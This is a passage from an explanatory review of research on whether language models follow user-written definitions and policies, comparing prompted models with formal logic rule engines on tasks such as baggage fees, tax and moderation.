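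Other systems give worded rules a stricter form. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes learned rules that each have a trigger and exceptions. One rule predicts that a conference will reject a paper if the reviewers complain of limited novelty or missing comparisons, unless the criticisms are fixable and no reviewer recommends rejection. If no rule applies, the system predicts acceptance. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), experts write logical rules about which visual concepts a picture must or must not contain, and a trained model detects the concepts. Such rules can express far more than a list of keywords, but a person or model still has to decide what counts as an undefined term like "limited novelty".

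### Do language models follow the definitions people give them?

A written definition is useful only if the model applies it. Normally this is hard to check, because a model that ignores the definition of "protest" and uses the word's ordinary meaning will usually give the same answers as one that applies it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by shuffling the definitions in three sets of categories for political texts, so that "rally", for example, might have another category's definition. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the shuffled definitions for only 3 to 13 percent of the texts. It gave the original label for 21 to 56 percent, and most of its other answers matched neither. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, followed the shuffled definitions for about a quarter of the texts in two of the sets and none in the third.

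Labelled examples influenced the models much more than written definitions did. When every definition was moved to a different label but the examples in the prompt kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. If a selection panel rewrote its criteria to require teaching but left its old decisions in the prompt as examples, the model could therefore keep following the old policy. Further training on texts with the original labels made the models more accurate in ordinary tests but did not reliably make them better at following the new definitions.

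This is a harsh test, because few users want "rally" to mean something else entirely. They are more likely to want a slightly narrower or wider meaning than usual. Mishra and colleagues did not test that, and they used older open models.

Newer models have done better with definitions that keep their usual names. In *Between the Commits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 used a written guide to sort instructions from a software project. The researchers had first tried the guide on a sample and added notes about borderline cases. On 512 other instructions, the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A human researcher who labelled 55 instructions agreed with each model a little less (kappa of about 0.71). The models can apparently apply a carefully written guide much as a person would, though one person and 55 cases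 provide only a rough estimate.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave two moderation systems the harder task of identifying which written rule, if any, a post had broken. Both were far from perfect. Showing one of them similar past decisions raised its score by 5 to 22 points, so examples helped even when the system already had the full list of rules. The wording of a rule can matter too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an AI agent's republication of copyrighted health information safe three times in a row, then unsafe after the researchers rephrased the policy without changing its meaning.

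### What a rule can guarantee

An ordinary program can apply a rule such as "never reject anyone paid less than 10,000" the same way every time. It can also list every employee the rule affects before anyone uses the rule. A user can read an instruction to a language model, but must test cases to learn how the model applies it. The model can judge most cases while the program blocks any decision that breaks the rule. The rule is then a hard constraint, even though nobody can read how the model reaches its decisions.

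Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, go further and leave all the reasoning to a program. A language model translates a written policy into formal logic once. For each new question, a language model extracts the facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a logic solver works out the answer. The table shows the range of accuracy across four models for this method and for giving a language model the whole policy as an instruction.

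| Policy | Policy as an instruction | Facts extracted, then logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 0.01–0.38 | 0.61–1.00 |
| Income tax | 0.00–0.07 | 0.31 |
| Basketball player transfers | 0.25–0.39 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Workplace conduct | 0.95–0.96 | 0.93–0.97 |

Logic helped most with baggage fees, where the facts are easy to establish but the calculation is long. It didn't help with workplace conduct, where the rules were simple and the difficult part was deciding whether someone's behaviour fitted the description. The language model had to make that judgement with or without logic. A comment filter has the same difficulty. A rule can allow insults aimed at parties and forbid those aimed at people, but any definition of "insult" will rely on another word that needs judgement.

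In the tax results, all four models scored exactly 0.31, which suggests that the errors came mainly from the translated policy they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps. A program also applies a faulty rule as reliably as a correct one, so someone who knows the policy has to check the translation.

### The case against writing rules by hand

The evidence for formal rules may soon be out of date. Nair and colleagues tested four models, none of them among the strongest available in 2026. Even in 2024, with a much weaker model than today's, written instructions gave people a higher F1 than keyword rules did and required less than half the reading. If a model can apply a written guide about as well as a colleague would, translating the guide into logic adds work and a new source of mistakes.

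Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) set out to defend formal rules in *Confidently Wrong*, but they also provide some of the best evidence against such rules. Their test questions involved policies with exceptions to exceptions, such as "candidates need teaching experience, unless they have large grants, unless those grants have expired". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law wrong, and it got all seven wrong again in each of ten repeats. By April, a model with the same name missed only about one of the 68. On 20 especially difficult insurance questions, GPT-5.4 and the formal rule engine both got perfect scores, and three other model set-ups each missed the same question.

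The engine also answered all 225 questions in the main benchmark correctly, but the answers it had to match came from the same formal rules, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy in real use. Better evidence comes from an outside set of 949 legal questions, on which it was significantly more accurate than all three leading models in the comparison. The paper comes from Aethis, which makes the engine, so independent researchers would need to confirm the result.

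Simpson and colleagues argue that the improvement between March and April is a reason to use formal rules, because the model's behaviour changed without announcement and a later change could make it worse. They also found that a better instruction did not solve the original problem. When they told Claude to check each exemption separately, wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but 20 wrong approvals appeared. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study had similar trouble when they tried to narrow one part of an instruction. A formal rule stays the same until someone edits it, and the editor can check which cases the edit affects. These advantages apply to the whole decision only if the facts are already in the table. If a language model has to decide whether a comment is an insult, a change in the model can alter the outcome even if the rule stays the same.

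Even with better models, users still have to specify what they want. For example, no model can predict with certainty whether a particular user objects to the word "fool". The user can indicate this by labelling a few comments, adding a line to an instruction or writing a rule. In a personal comment filter, where a wrong decision usually does little harm, the quickest of these methods may be enough. An office that decides on welfare benefits has more reason to do the work of writing and checking formal rules, because it has to apply the same conditions to every applicant and explain each refusal.
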